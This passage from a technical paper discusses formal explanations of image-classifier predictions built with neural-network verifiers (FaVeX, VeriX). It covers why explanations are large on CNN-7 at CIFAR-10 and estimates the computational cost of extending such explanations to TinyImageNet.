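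The explanations are probably large partly because the radius is large. CNN-7 was trained for a radius of 2/255, an eighth of the radius in this experiment. The published networks of this kind are provably robust on about 63% of test images at 2/255, and for those images the explanation would be empty. A larger radius produces more nonempty explanations, but it also lets more pixels affect the prediction and makes more ReLUs unstable. At 4/255, for example, the explanations might be smaller and faster to compute, but De Palma and colleagues report no CNN-7 results for CIFAR-10 at other radii.

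Explanation size also varies with the network. At 2/255, explanations for the network with 100 ReLUs averaged 204 pixels, while Wu and colleagues reported 466 for a fully connected network at about 2.5/255. The two networks were trained differently. Wu and colleagues also left out images on which the network was robust, which would raise the average, and De Palma and colleagues do not mention doing so.

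An explanation can also be large because it has to rule out every rival class. Wang and colleagues criticize VeriX for this, because its explanations may mostly reflect the risk of confusion with the nearest class, even if that mistake is fairly harmless. The same criticism applies to FaVeX, but each FaVeX counterexample shows a class the network can switch to, so a program could group the counterfactual pixels by rival class. A user could then look first at the pixels involved in the most dangerous mistakes.

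**A user who needs only the guarantee could stop much earlier.** The usual procedure found no counterexamples on CNN-7, so the two procedures must have run the same tests until the first undecided pixel. After that, FaVeX can free another pixel only if the verifier proves robustness for a larger set than one it has just failed on, which should be rare. So FaVeX must have found nearly all of the 291 invariants before the first undecided pixel, and testing pixels in batches can usually find that pixel in about 20 runs. FaVeX spent most of the remaining time sorting the other pixels into unknowns and counterfactuals.

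### No explanations yet on TinyImageNet

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a formal explanation of a TinyImageNet prediction. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their FAME results as the first abstract formal explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10. The experiments by Bassan and colleagues and by De Palma and colleagues also went no further than CIFAR-10.

Contest results from Kaulen and colleagues show that existing verifiers can handle single robustness questions on TinyImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses OVAL, the verifier behind FaVeX, on TinyImageNet with a 600-second limit. The main obstacle to computing an explanation is that it needs many such runs.

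FaVeX took an average of 6.4 seconds per pixel on CNN-7. At that speed, explaining a full TinyImageNet image of 4,096 pixels would take more than seven hours. If each pixel also took four times as long, because the image has four times the area, one explanation would take about 29 hours.

The 199 rival classes add further work. OVAL can bound the smallest margin directly by adding layers that compute the minimum of all the margins, using the identity

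$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

With 199 margins, this adds at least 198 ReLUs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reduces the number on TinyImageNet by leaving out every rival class that a quick bound has already ruled out. An explainer could do the same, but it would have to recheck the rival classes as more pixels became free.

Stopping at the first undecided pixel would avoid most of these runs. Going from CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixels to TinyImageNet's 4,096 adds only two halvings, so the search would need only a few more runs. FaVeX would also have to compute 4,096 bounds to order the pixels, but a GPU can compute many in parallel. Existing tools therefore look able to produce a valid explanation on TinyImageNet, although it would probably cover much of the image and contain many pixels that a stronger verifier could remove.
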